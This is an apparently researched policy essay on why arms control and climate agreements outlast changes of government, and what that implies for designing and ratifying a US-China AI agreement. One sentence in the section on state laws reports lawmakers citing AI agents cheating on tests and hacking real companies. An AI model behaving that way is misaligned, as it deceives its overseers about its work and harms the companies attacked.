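New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, and because the Senate had approved that text in 2010, the American and Russian presidents could agree to extend the treaty without another Senate vote. Trump's negotiators spent 2020 trying to bring in China and cover more types of warhead, but they reached no agreement with Russia. Biden took office with 16 days left and extended the treaty for the full five years. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have lapsed in February 2021.

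Russia then did the most to weaken New START. Both countries had paused inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits on weapons. The United States responded by no longer sharing most of its own data. The limits stayed in place for the treaty's last three years, but neither side could check the other's compliance through on-site inspections.

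In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump first called this a good idea but did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

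Those six months ended without a new agreement. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reported in August 2026 that the two sides were not holding talks on one. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The association campaigns for arms control, but this factual point is hard to dispute. As of December 2026, no successor to New START is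 being negotiated, and no treaty limits the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia.

New START expired without any president withdrawing from it, although most voters in both parties favoured such treaties. An agreement with an end date lapses unless the president at the time is willing to renew it, while one of unlimited duration continues until somebody acts to end it.

### What separates the agreements that lasted

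The United States has stayed in several arms control treaties through every change of president. These include the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also include one convention that bans biological weapons and another that bans chemical weapons.

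| Agreement | Senate vote | Did others break it? | What staying cost the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 80–19 | In minor ways | Little, because underground tests remained legal | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 83–15 | Yes, including Iraq and North Korea | Little, because it could keep its weapons | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 90–0 | Yes, the Soviet Union on a huge scale | Little, because Nixon had already ended the programme | In force |
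| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26 | Yes, including Syria | Inspections, and destroying old weapons | In force |
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 | Yes, with a Soviet radar in the 1980s | No national missile defence | Left |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | Yes, Russia | No medium-range land-based missiles | Left |
| Open Skies | No roll call | Yes, Russia | Little, apart from replacing old aircraft | Left |
| UN climate convention | Voice vote, no opposition | Not a reason given | Little directly | Leaving |
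| Iran deal | None | Not according to inspectors | Lifting sanctions | Left |
| Paris Agreement | None | Targets are not binding | Pressure to cut emissions | Left twice |

The original margin in the Senate does not help explain which agreements survived. Presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously, while the more contested Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force. The votes reflected the views of senators at the time, few of whom were still in office when a president decided to withdraw.

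Violations explain American withdrawals from treaties less than presidents have suggested. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, and the United States stayed in. It also stayed in the ABM Treaty after Soviet officials admitted in 1989 that a radar station in Siberia was a violation. George W. Bush left that treaty twelve years later without accusing Russia of violating it. A Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty did matter, because it persuaded NATO allies to accept the American withdrawal, but Obama had faced the same violation and stayed in.

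Legal form matters, but it does not guarantee survival. All four survivors are Article II treaties, but so are four of the agreements that presidents left or are leaving. Treaties did last much longer. The ABM and INF treaties each survived seven presidential elections, whereas the Iran deal and the first American membership of Paris did not survive one. Some of that difference is probably due to the period, because Trump left agreements of every form within a few years. Some agreements without a Senate vote have also lasted, such as the 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which still works.

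The clearest difference between the agreements presidents left and those they kept is how much they conflicted with what American politicians and officials wanted. The ABM Treaty stood in the way of missile defence, which Republican politicians had wanted since Reagan, and the INF Treaty banned missiles that some officials wanted in Asia. The Paris Agreement reflected a climate policy that most Republican leaders rejected. The agreements that survived prohibit things the United States had given up or had no wish to do, while holding many other countries to the same rules. Leaving the Biological Weapons Convention would gain a president nothing. Bush rejected a proposal for inspections under it in 2001, partly to protect the biotechnology industry, but kept the convention itself. In 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help verify it.

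Each burdensome agreement also had determined opponents waiting for a sympathetic president. John Bolton was the State Department's senior arms control official when Bush left the ABM Treaty. He was Trump's national security adviser when Trump left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, both of which he had long opposed.

The comparison covers only ten agreements, and it is easy to judge an agreement's burden light once it has survived. Open Skies does not fit the pattern, since Trump left it even though it imposed little burden. The climate convention does not fit either, unless its burden includes the policies that its opponents associate with it.

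These cases can't prove that the pattern applies to AI, but if it did, it would favour modest agreements. A channel for reporting AI incidents would resemble the hotline. A ban on using AI to build biological weapons would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, because no American company or general wants to build them. A cap on computing power would be more like the ABM Treaty. It would stop American companies from building something that many politicians want, and its opponents would still be there when a new president took office.

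### What studies of exit have found

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawals were infrequent, given how many countries belong to each agreement, but they were a normal part of how treaties work, contrary to the common belief that countries almost never leave. He also argued that the right to leave encourages governments to join and to accept stricter terms, because they know they can get out, but also lets members threaten to leave in order to change the terms. Helfer's count gives a forgotten shipping agreement the same weight as a major arms treaty, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds of withdrawal from an agreement as contentious as one on AI.

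*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines why countries leave international organisations, using data on about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members, and when other members had left, especially a leading state. Nationalism at home, the usual explanation for Brexit and for Trump's exits, was not the main factor.

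These findings only partly fit the American cases. Differences between members help to explain why a president leaves an agreement with Russia or Iran, but American preferences on climate changed abruptly in 2017, 2021 and 2025 because a new president took office. Other countries also did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. An average across 493 organisations and seventy years can easily hide one country whose two parties want opposite things. If the finding about leading states carried over to an AI agreement among many countries, an American exit would be more dangerous than a smaller member's.

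Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office because almost every other country had stayed in it, but he could not rejoin the INF Treaty, which had ended for both sides. A US-China agreement on AI would likewise end if either country withdrew, because it would have no other members to keep it going.

### A survival calculation

A simple formula shows how quickly a small risk at each election adds up. Let *t* be the probability that the presidency changes party at an election, and *w* the probability that a president from the other party withdraws. The chance that an agreement is lost at one election is then *t* × *w*, and the chance that it survives *n* elections is:

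(1 − *tw*)ⁿ

Suppose that *t* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.5. The chance of losing the agreement at each election is 0.3, so it survives one election with probability 0.7, two with 0.49 and three with about 0.34. The value of *t* is realistic, since the presidency changed party at six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024. The value of *w* is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that a president of the other party withdraws (illustrative) | Survives 1 election | Survives 3 elections | Survives 7 elections |
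|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.10 | Under 0.01 |

If *w* had been 50%, the ABM and INF treaties would each have had only about a one in twelve chance of lasting through seven elections, so *w* was probably much lower for treaties of that period. For the Iran deal, *w* was high because nearly every Republican candidate in 2016 had promised to end or renegotiate it.

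The formula is too pessimistic in treating every change of party as a threat. If Democrats make an agreement, lose the White House and then win it back, the second change puts a friendly president in office. If only a newly elected president from the other party considers withdrawing, and that party does not reconsider while it holds the White House, the chance of an agreement surviving three elections is about 0.48 instead of 0.34.

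In other respects it is too optimistic. It assumes that presidents never leave agreements their own party made, although Republicans signed four of the six in the first table. It leaves out the chance that the other country will cheat or leave, or that an agreement will expire, as New START did. It also counts an agreement as surviving when a government has stopped taking part, as the United States had with the climate convention in 2025. But it also leaves out the chance that a president will rejoin an agreement, as Biden did with Paris.

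The formula also uses the same *w* at every election. An agreement that has been in force for years may gain defenders, such as companies that have built their business around its rules, which would lower *w*. *w* would rise if opposition to the agreement became part of a party's identity, as happened with climate policy.

### Whether public support stopped any exit

Public support did not prevent any of these exits. Trump left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and, twice, the Paris Agreement, though most Americans opposed leaving each time. New START expired even though most Americans wanted to keep limits on Russian and American nuclear weapons. Only the ABM Treaty exit had majority support, in a poll taken after Bush had announced it.

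The strongest evidence that public opinion had some influence is the delay in 2001, if Halperin was right about its causes. But the delay lasted only a few months, and he also wrote that the public usually follows a president who leads strongly on foreign policy and is indifferent when nobody does. Few people choose a president because of a treaty. Trump lost the 2020 election one day before the first Paris exit took effect, but the pandemic and the economy mattered far more.

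People with a direct stake in an agreement have had more success in preserving it. In April 2017 Trump was close to giving notice of withdrawal from the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to press accounts, his agriculture secretary showed him a map of the areas that would suffer, many of which had voted for him, and business leaders and the leaders of Canada and Mexico also urged him to stay. He renegotiated the agreement instead. Farmers and manufacturers knew what they would lose if it ended, while few voters could have said what they would lose without the INF Treaty.

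Public opinion can also help a country return to an agreement, but only through a change of president. After the November 2026 midterms, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari told reporters at the UN climate conference in Türkiye that her party's gains could be a first step toward rejoining the Paris Agreement. She did not expect the United States to resume its broader role on climate until a Democratic administration took office in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Voters who wanted to stay in the agreement in January 2025 would have waited four years by then.

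## Whether the terms and legal form can make an agreement last

An AI agreement can fail in the United States because the Senate refuses to approve it or a later president withdraws from it. Negotiators choose what the agreement demands, how long it runs and how a country may leave, and governments have used these choices to protect arms control, trade and climate agreements. Some measures that make leaving harder also make approval harder.

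### Concessions for reluctant senators

A president can win over doubtful senators by promising them something else they want. Before the Senate voted on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the heads of the armed services asked for four safeguards, and John F. Kennedy agreed. The United States would keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the air and get better at detecting Soviet tests. The treaty passed and is still in force. But the United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before it, so the treaty achieved less than it might have without the safeguards.

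Senators can also write the bargain into the resolution of consent. The New START resolution required the president to report to Congress if funding for nuclear modernisation fell short of Barack Obama's ten-year plan, and to say whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. In the next budget, Congress gave Obama about $400 million less than he requested, but he kept the United States in the treaty. The modernisation programme has continued since the treaty ended.

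Other conditions weaken the agreement itself. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Senators might demand that an AI treaty bar foreign inspectors from copying model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. American companies would have good reason to want that condition, but China could claim the same protection, and inspectors in both countries would learn less.

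The closest AI equivalent of modernisation money would be subsidies for American computing capacity. These could win votes, but they would speed up the technology the agreement is meant to slow. Money for defences against cyberattacks, or for detecting Chinese violations, would not have this drawback.

### An ordinary law instead of a treaty

A president needs fewer senators to pass an ordinary law than to approve a treaty, but the House must also agree. The table shows the vote count in the Senate that meets in January 2027, assuming all 100 senators vote and all 56 Democrats are in favour.

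| Route | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House vote | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | 11 | None | New START |
| Ordinary law | 60 to end debate | 4 | Majority | 1972 limits on offensive missiles |
| Ordinary law under fast-track rules | 51 | None | Majority | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Agreement under a framework law, after a review period | None | None | None | Nuclear cooperation with China |

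The last two routes need fewer votes only because Congress has already passed another law. Under fast-track rules, Congress sets goals for the negotiators and promises to vote after limited debate and without amendments. The most recent fast-track law for trade passed the Senate by 60 votes to 38 in 2015 and expired in 2021. A president would still have to find the four Republicans, but could look for them before opponents had a text to attack.

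The framework route comes from the Atomic Energy Act. If an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation meets the act's conditions, it takes effect after Congress has had 90 days in session to review it. Opponents can stop it only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. The United States made agreements with China this way in 1985 and 2015, and the second runs for 30 years. Congress can still delay an agreement. It added conditions to the 1985 one, which American companies could not use until Bill Clinton certified in 1998 that China had met them.

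A similar law for AI could authorise any agreement that bound China equally and included inspections. It would also satisfy the 1961 law on arms limits. But the president, who will be Donald Trump until January 2029, would have to sign the law and then want to use it.

### Laws that forbid withdrawal

Congress can also try to stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, sponsored a NATO provision that became part of the annual defence law in December 2023. It bars the president from suspending, ending or leaving the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and it denies him funding to do so.

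It is unclear whether the provision is constitutional. Its defenders point out that the Constitution does not mention withdrawing from treaties and that Congress ended the country's treaties with France by law in 1798. In a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. The Justice Department argued the opposite in its 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, saying that the president alone conducts diplomacy and that giving notice of withdrawal is part of it. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the president on which governments to recognise, but it declined to give him unlimited power over foreign affairs.

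A court might never rule on the question. Judges usually refuse to hear suits by individual members of Congress, so Congress as a body, or a company that the withdrawal harmed, would probably have to sue. Meanwhile, other governments could accept the president's notice of withdrawal as valid. A president could also stay in an AI agreement but stop admitting inspectors, and China would then have little reason to comply.

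Passing such a law after ratification would not make the treaty vote harder. But Congress protected NATO because both parties supported it. An agreement that only one party liked would be less likely to get that protection, even though it would need it more.

### Notice periods, fixed terms and renewal

A long notice period gives a new president time to cancel a predecessor's withdrawal from an agreement, because international law lets a government revoke its notice before it takes effect. The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect 77 days before Joe Biden took office. If the notice period had been eleven weeks longer, he could have cancelled the withdrawal instead of rejoining.

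A notice period of four years or more would outlast the term of any president who gave it. However, it would also hold the United States to an agreement that had stopped working. A country may suspend a treaty that its partner has seriously broken, but senators might doubt that the government could prove cheating on AI in time.

A fixed term can make an agreement easier to ratify, since senators may accept for ten years what they would refuse for ever. But unless somebody acts, the agreement ends, as New START did. Some agreements make extension easier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members met and extended it indefinitely without returning to their legislatures. The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 runs for 16 years, with a joint review after six. If a government declines to extend it at that review, the three countries meet every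 year and can agree to an extension at any point before the 16 years end. That gives the government about ten years, including at least two US presidential elections, to change its mind. However, any member can leave on six months' notice.

The agreement can also delay its most demanding obligations. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Specified work would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Wagman, who chaired a risk group at the international body that sets standards against money laundering, considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Such an agreement would be easier to approve, because senators would not be voting to slow anything immediately. But when a warning sign appeared, the president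 in office would have to acknowledge it, knowing that this would require slowing or pausing the work.

### Which terms voters prefer

The best evidence on how an agreement's terms affect public support comes from climate policy. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) ran a conjoint experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Respondents chose between pairs of agreements with randomly assigned features, which let the researchers measure how each feature affected support. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared the cost in a way they considered fair, and included more countries. They also preferred a small penalty for countries that missed their targets to no penalty. The terms affected support in much the same way in all four countries.

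It is less clear whether voters insist on reciprocity. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed surveys from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey, 76% of Americans said that the United States should do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less, and 24% said it should do only as much as others. When the question was worded differently, 12% of Americans wanted to act only if other countries did. In 1997, the Senate had demanded more reciprocity than most of these respondents, voting 95 to 0 against a climate agreement without limits for developing countries.

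The survey questions did not mention cost, which probably explains part of the difference. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* found that people were more willing to support costly climate policies when other countries acted too. AI is probably closer to this case of costly policies, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. If so, a treaty that binds China should be easier to defend than unilateral American restraint, but this is an inference from climate policy.

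For *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. Only unconditional pledges by one government raised support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. An American promise to act only if the other side does might therefore satisfy senators but do nothing to win over the public elsewhere.

Tingley and Tomz also found that many people would support economic sanctions against heavy polluters, and that support was stronger if the polluter was breaking a treaty. This gives binding agreements an advantage over political commitments. If the same is true of AI, a president who wanted to punish China for cheating would have more public support if the cheating broke a treaty.

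The nearest equivalent on AI is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which used the conjoint method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other choices. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. The experiment did not vary whether a rival country had to comply, who paid, or what happened to those that broke the rules. No published experiment on an AI agreement appears to have tested those terms.

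### Domestic law and agencies

Domestic law survives withdrawal from an international agreement, and repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. The changes that Congress made to the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, for example, would remain in force if the United States left the protocol.

Domestic law can also make an agreement easier to abandon. Obama lifted sanctions on Iran mostly by signing waivers that he had to renew every few months, which left the sanctions laws in place. Trump could restore the sanctions by declining to renew the waivers. If a president loosened chip controls for China in the same way, the next president could tighten them just as easily.

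An agency that a president creates alone is easier for a successor to change than a law. Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without legislation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the institute and gave it a new mission, though its staff could still test models.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body that companies would fund and the federal government would oversee, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become binding. Industry funding would make the body less dependent on yearly votes in Congress, but it would rely more on the companies whose models it tested.

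State laws also survive a change of president. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. Such laws could keep some testing in place after the United States left an agreement. But Congress can override them, as Senator Ted Cruz has tried to get it to do, and they do not bind China.

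### The AI companies' call for a slowdown

Businesses helped win Senate approval of the Kigali Amendment and helped keep Trump in NAFTA. In 2026, the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, the first such call from a leading AI company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

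The companies' leaders followed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by testing models before release, then a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, and finally a general slowdown or pause. His order matches the record of arms control, in which the treaties that survived mostly banned things the United States did not want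 to do.

Amodei supports slowing AI development, but he wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Those companies would therefore have a reason to defend an agreement that bound China, and to abandon it if they thought China was cheating.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they would not, he said, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the rules. Axios noted in July that large companies can manage a complex certification process far more easily than start-ups.

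Two of the companies promised to adopt one of Amodei's less demanding proposals without waiting for a law. He wrote that Anthropic would give independent evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing development while rivals continue, so these promises are weak evidence of how the companies would behave under a real limit.

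The advantage to established companies that critics object to might also make an agreement last. If the rules kept out new competitors, these companies would lose money when a president withdrew from the agreement, so they would lobby against withdrawal. Negotiators may have to accept some of the advantage that Gomez complains about to get that support, or find another group that would lose from withdrawal.

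### What a published draft would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, defined in the paper as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

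None of the fifteen articles covers entry into force, although several deadlines are counted from that date. For example, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Senators would want the treaty to start only after China had ratified it. Requiring too many ratifications can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, and is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature.

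The verification terms would give each side's critics something to attack. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing each training run between the two thresholds, so opponents could say that China had a veto over American AI. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would need the consent of both governments, so either could block an inspection of itself. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for blocked inspections.

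The thresholds would also have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers who stayed within the limit could train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore lets a technical body adjust the numbers, and lets the American and Chinese governments amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Senators would be consenting to a text that the president could later change without them, so they would probably add a condition against such changes. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that decisions made under the Montreal Protocol after ratification were not enforceable law in the United States. An implementing law would therefore have to let an agency adopt new thresholds.

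The exit terms are harsher than those of past arms control treaties. The agreement has no end date, and a country may leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A president could complete the withdrawal within one term, but during those 12 months the country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or attack its facilities. The notes to the draft also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

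These terms would remove the main reason for leaving, which is to build more powerful AI. They would work only if the departing country complied or feared an attack, and the United States would be the least likely to fear one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt their treaty. They suggest starting with joint declarations, then secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, before any binding limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles the second stage and did not need a vote in Congress.

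### When a stricter exit clause is worth its cost

A senator who would accept limits on AI might still refuse to give up the right to withdraw from an agreement. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) identified a related problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The longer governments expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because a bad deal would hurt them for longer.

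An invented example shows how far a stricter exit clause can lower the chance of approval and still be worth having. Suppose a treaty with an ordinary exit clause has a 40% chance of approval, the presidency changes party at 60% of elections, and a president from the other party would have a 25% chance of leaving the treaty. By the formula used for past exits, the treaty would have a 61% chance of surviving three elections once approved, so the chance of both approval and survival is about 25%. If a stricter clause cuts the chance of leaving to 10%, the chance of survival rises to 83%. But if it also cuts the chance of approval to 20%, the chance of both falls to 17%. The stricter clause is worth having only if the chance of approval stays above about 30%.

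Supporters could avoid some of this difficulty by making the notice period for withdrawal longer over time. For example, a country might have to give six months' notice during the first five years, and two years' notice after a joint review had found that both countries were complying. Senators would be voting for a treaty that was easy to leave while untested, though they would have to accept at the start that leaving would become harder.

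## Ratification in other countries

Every government that joined an AI agreement would need approval at home and could later leave. Few other countries require two-thirds of a legislative chamber to agree. In most countries important to AI, a government can usually ratify what it has signed, so changes of government and disputes with other countries matter more than parliamentary vote counts.

### Who ratifies

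| | Who approves ratification | Who decides on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government, after Parliament has had the treaty for 21 sitting days | Usually the government alone |
| European Union | The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, usually with the European Parliament's consent | The Council, normally by the same route |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | The same committee |
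| Russia | Both houses of parliament pass a law, which the president signs | The same |

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, but Parliament does not have to vote on it. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, ministers must explain why they still want it, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons could repeat this indefinitely but has never done so, because the government normally has a majority and controls most of the timetable. The House of Lords can object but cannot delay a treaty. Ministers can also decide to leave a treaty, unless leaving would take away rights under British law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that leaving the EU would do so and therefore needed an act of Parliament.

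The EU can ratify a treaty alone if it controls the whole subject, but where member states keep some control, each of them must usually ratify too. This requirement allowed the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, to hold up the EU's trade agreement with Canada in October 2016. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so an AI treaty that opened military computing sites to inspectors would probably need approval in all 27 member states.

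In China the Standing Committee carries out decisions that Communist Party leaders have already made. It approved the Paris Agreement in September 2016, less than five months after China signed. Russia's parliament now works in much the same way, but it did not always. Communists and nationalists in the lower house, the Duma, delayed START II, a nuclear arms treaty signed in January 1993, until April 2000, and gave way only after an election had weakened them.

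### Three reversals

Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 emissions were about 17% above it. Stephen Harper, whose Conservatives had taken office in 2006, had once called Kyoto "a socialist scheme". In 2007 the opposition parties outvoted his minority government and passed a law requiring a plan to meet the target. Harper won a majority in May 2011, and in December his environment minister announced that Canada would leave. The minister said that staying would cost about C$14 billion and that the protocol could not work without the United States and China.

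A law professor sued, arguing that the 2007 law barred the government from withdrawing. He lost, and by then the new majority had already repealed the law. Voters had not asked for the withdrawal. Polls in the 2000s usually found more Canadians for the protocol than against it, and the Conservatives won their majority with just under 40% of the vote, in an election mostly about other things. A change of governing party caused the withdrawal, although the American refusal to join gave the new government one of its best arguments.

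Voters had more influence in Australia. John Howard's conservative government signed Kyoto in 1998 but announced in 2002 that it would not ratify, although the protocol would have let Australia's emissions rise by 8%. A long drought then made climate change a more pressing issue. In 2006, 68% of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that the country should act now even at significant cost. Both main parties promised emissions trading before the 2007 election, so Kyoto was the clearest difference between them on climate. Labor won, and Kevin Rudd signed the ratification document on his first day as prime minister. Howard probably lost more votes over his workplace laws than over Kyoto.

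By 2012, only 36% of Australians polled by the Lowy Institute gave the same answer. The conservative government elected in 2013 repealed Labor's carbon price but kept Australia in the Kyoto Protocol. The carbon price cost voters more than the treaty, whose easy target Australia was already meeting.

Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without a change of government. Vladimir Putin's government had ratified the treaty in 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected it. In a speech in October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suggested that Russia could "mirror" the American position by revoking its ratification. The Duma agreed by 415 votes to 0, and Putin signed the law on 2 November, four weeks after the speech. Russia remains a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running, and said it would not test nuclear weapons unless the United States did.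 The purpose of the revocation was to put pressure on the United States, and neither voters nor parties had any visible part in it.

China could suspend its obligations under an AI agreement within weeks of an American withdrawal, though this is an inference from one Russian case. It might also not ratify before the United States does. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it.

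### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires governments to make their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks and to provide remedies. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may be, so it would do little to prevent companies from losing control of one.

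The Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments choose how to deal with private companies, an option the United States pressed for during the negotiations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU and Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

The US, Britain and the EU were among the ten that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others followed, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China and Russia have not signed. The EU ratified on 15 May and was still the only signatory to have done so by late October.

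The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and would take effect about three months later. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. If these were complete by the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect by 1 April 2027.

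The European Parliament easily approved the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The 455 votes in favor were 72% of the total including abstentions, enough to meet a US-style two-thirds rule. The EU will carry out the convention through its AI Act of 2024, so members were mostly endorsing rules the EU already had, as the US Senate did with the Kigali Amendment.

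No parliament appears to have rejected the convention. Britain's government has had a large Commons majority since it signed and could have ratified within months, but more than two years later it has not done so. This suggests that low priority can delay a treaty as much as opposition can.

Joe Biden's administration signed the convention. Donald Trump has not sent it to the Senate and, as far as the public record shows, has not renounced the signature. George W. Bush did renounce a treaty signature in 2002, when he told the UN that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court.

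### What people outside the United States think

British opinion is at least as cautious as American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans. The poll was commissioned by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and asked about domestic law, so it probably overstates support for a treaty with costs attached. In a larger survey that year by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

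Many Europeans also trust the EU to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A US-China agreement might therefore meet some suspicion in Europe, even among people who want strict rules. The seven-country experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that putting safety first mattered much more to people than whether the rules were national or international. European voters may accept an international agreement mainly because it is strict.

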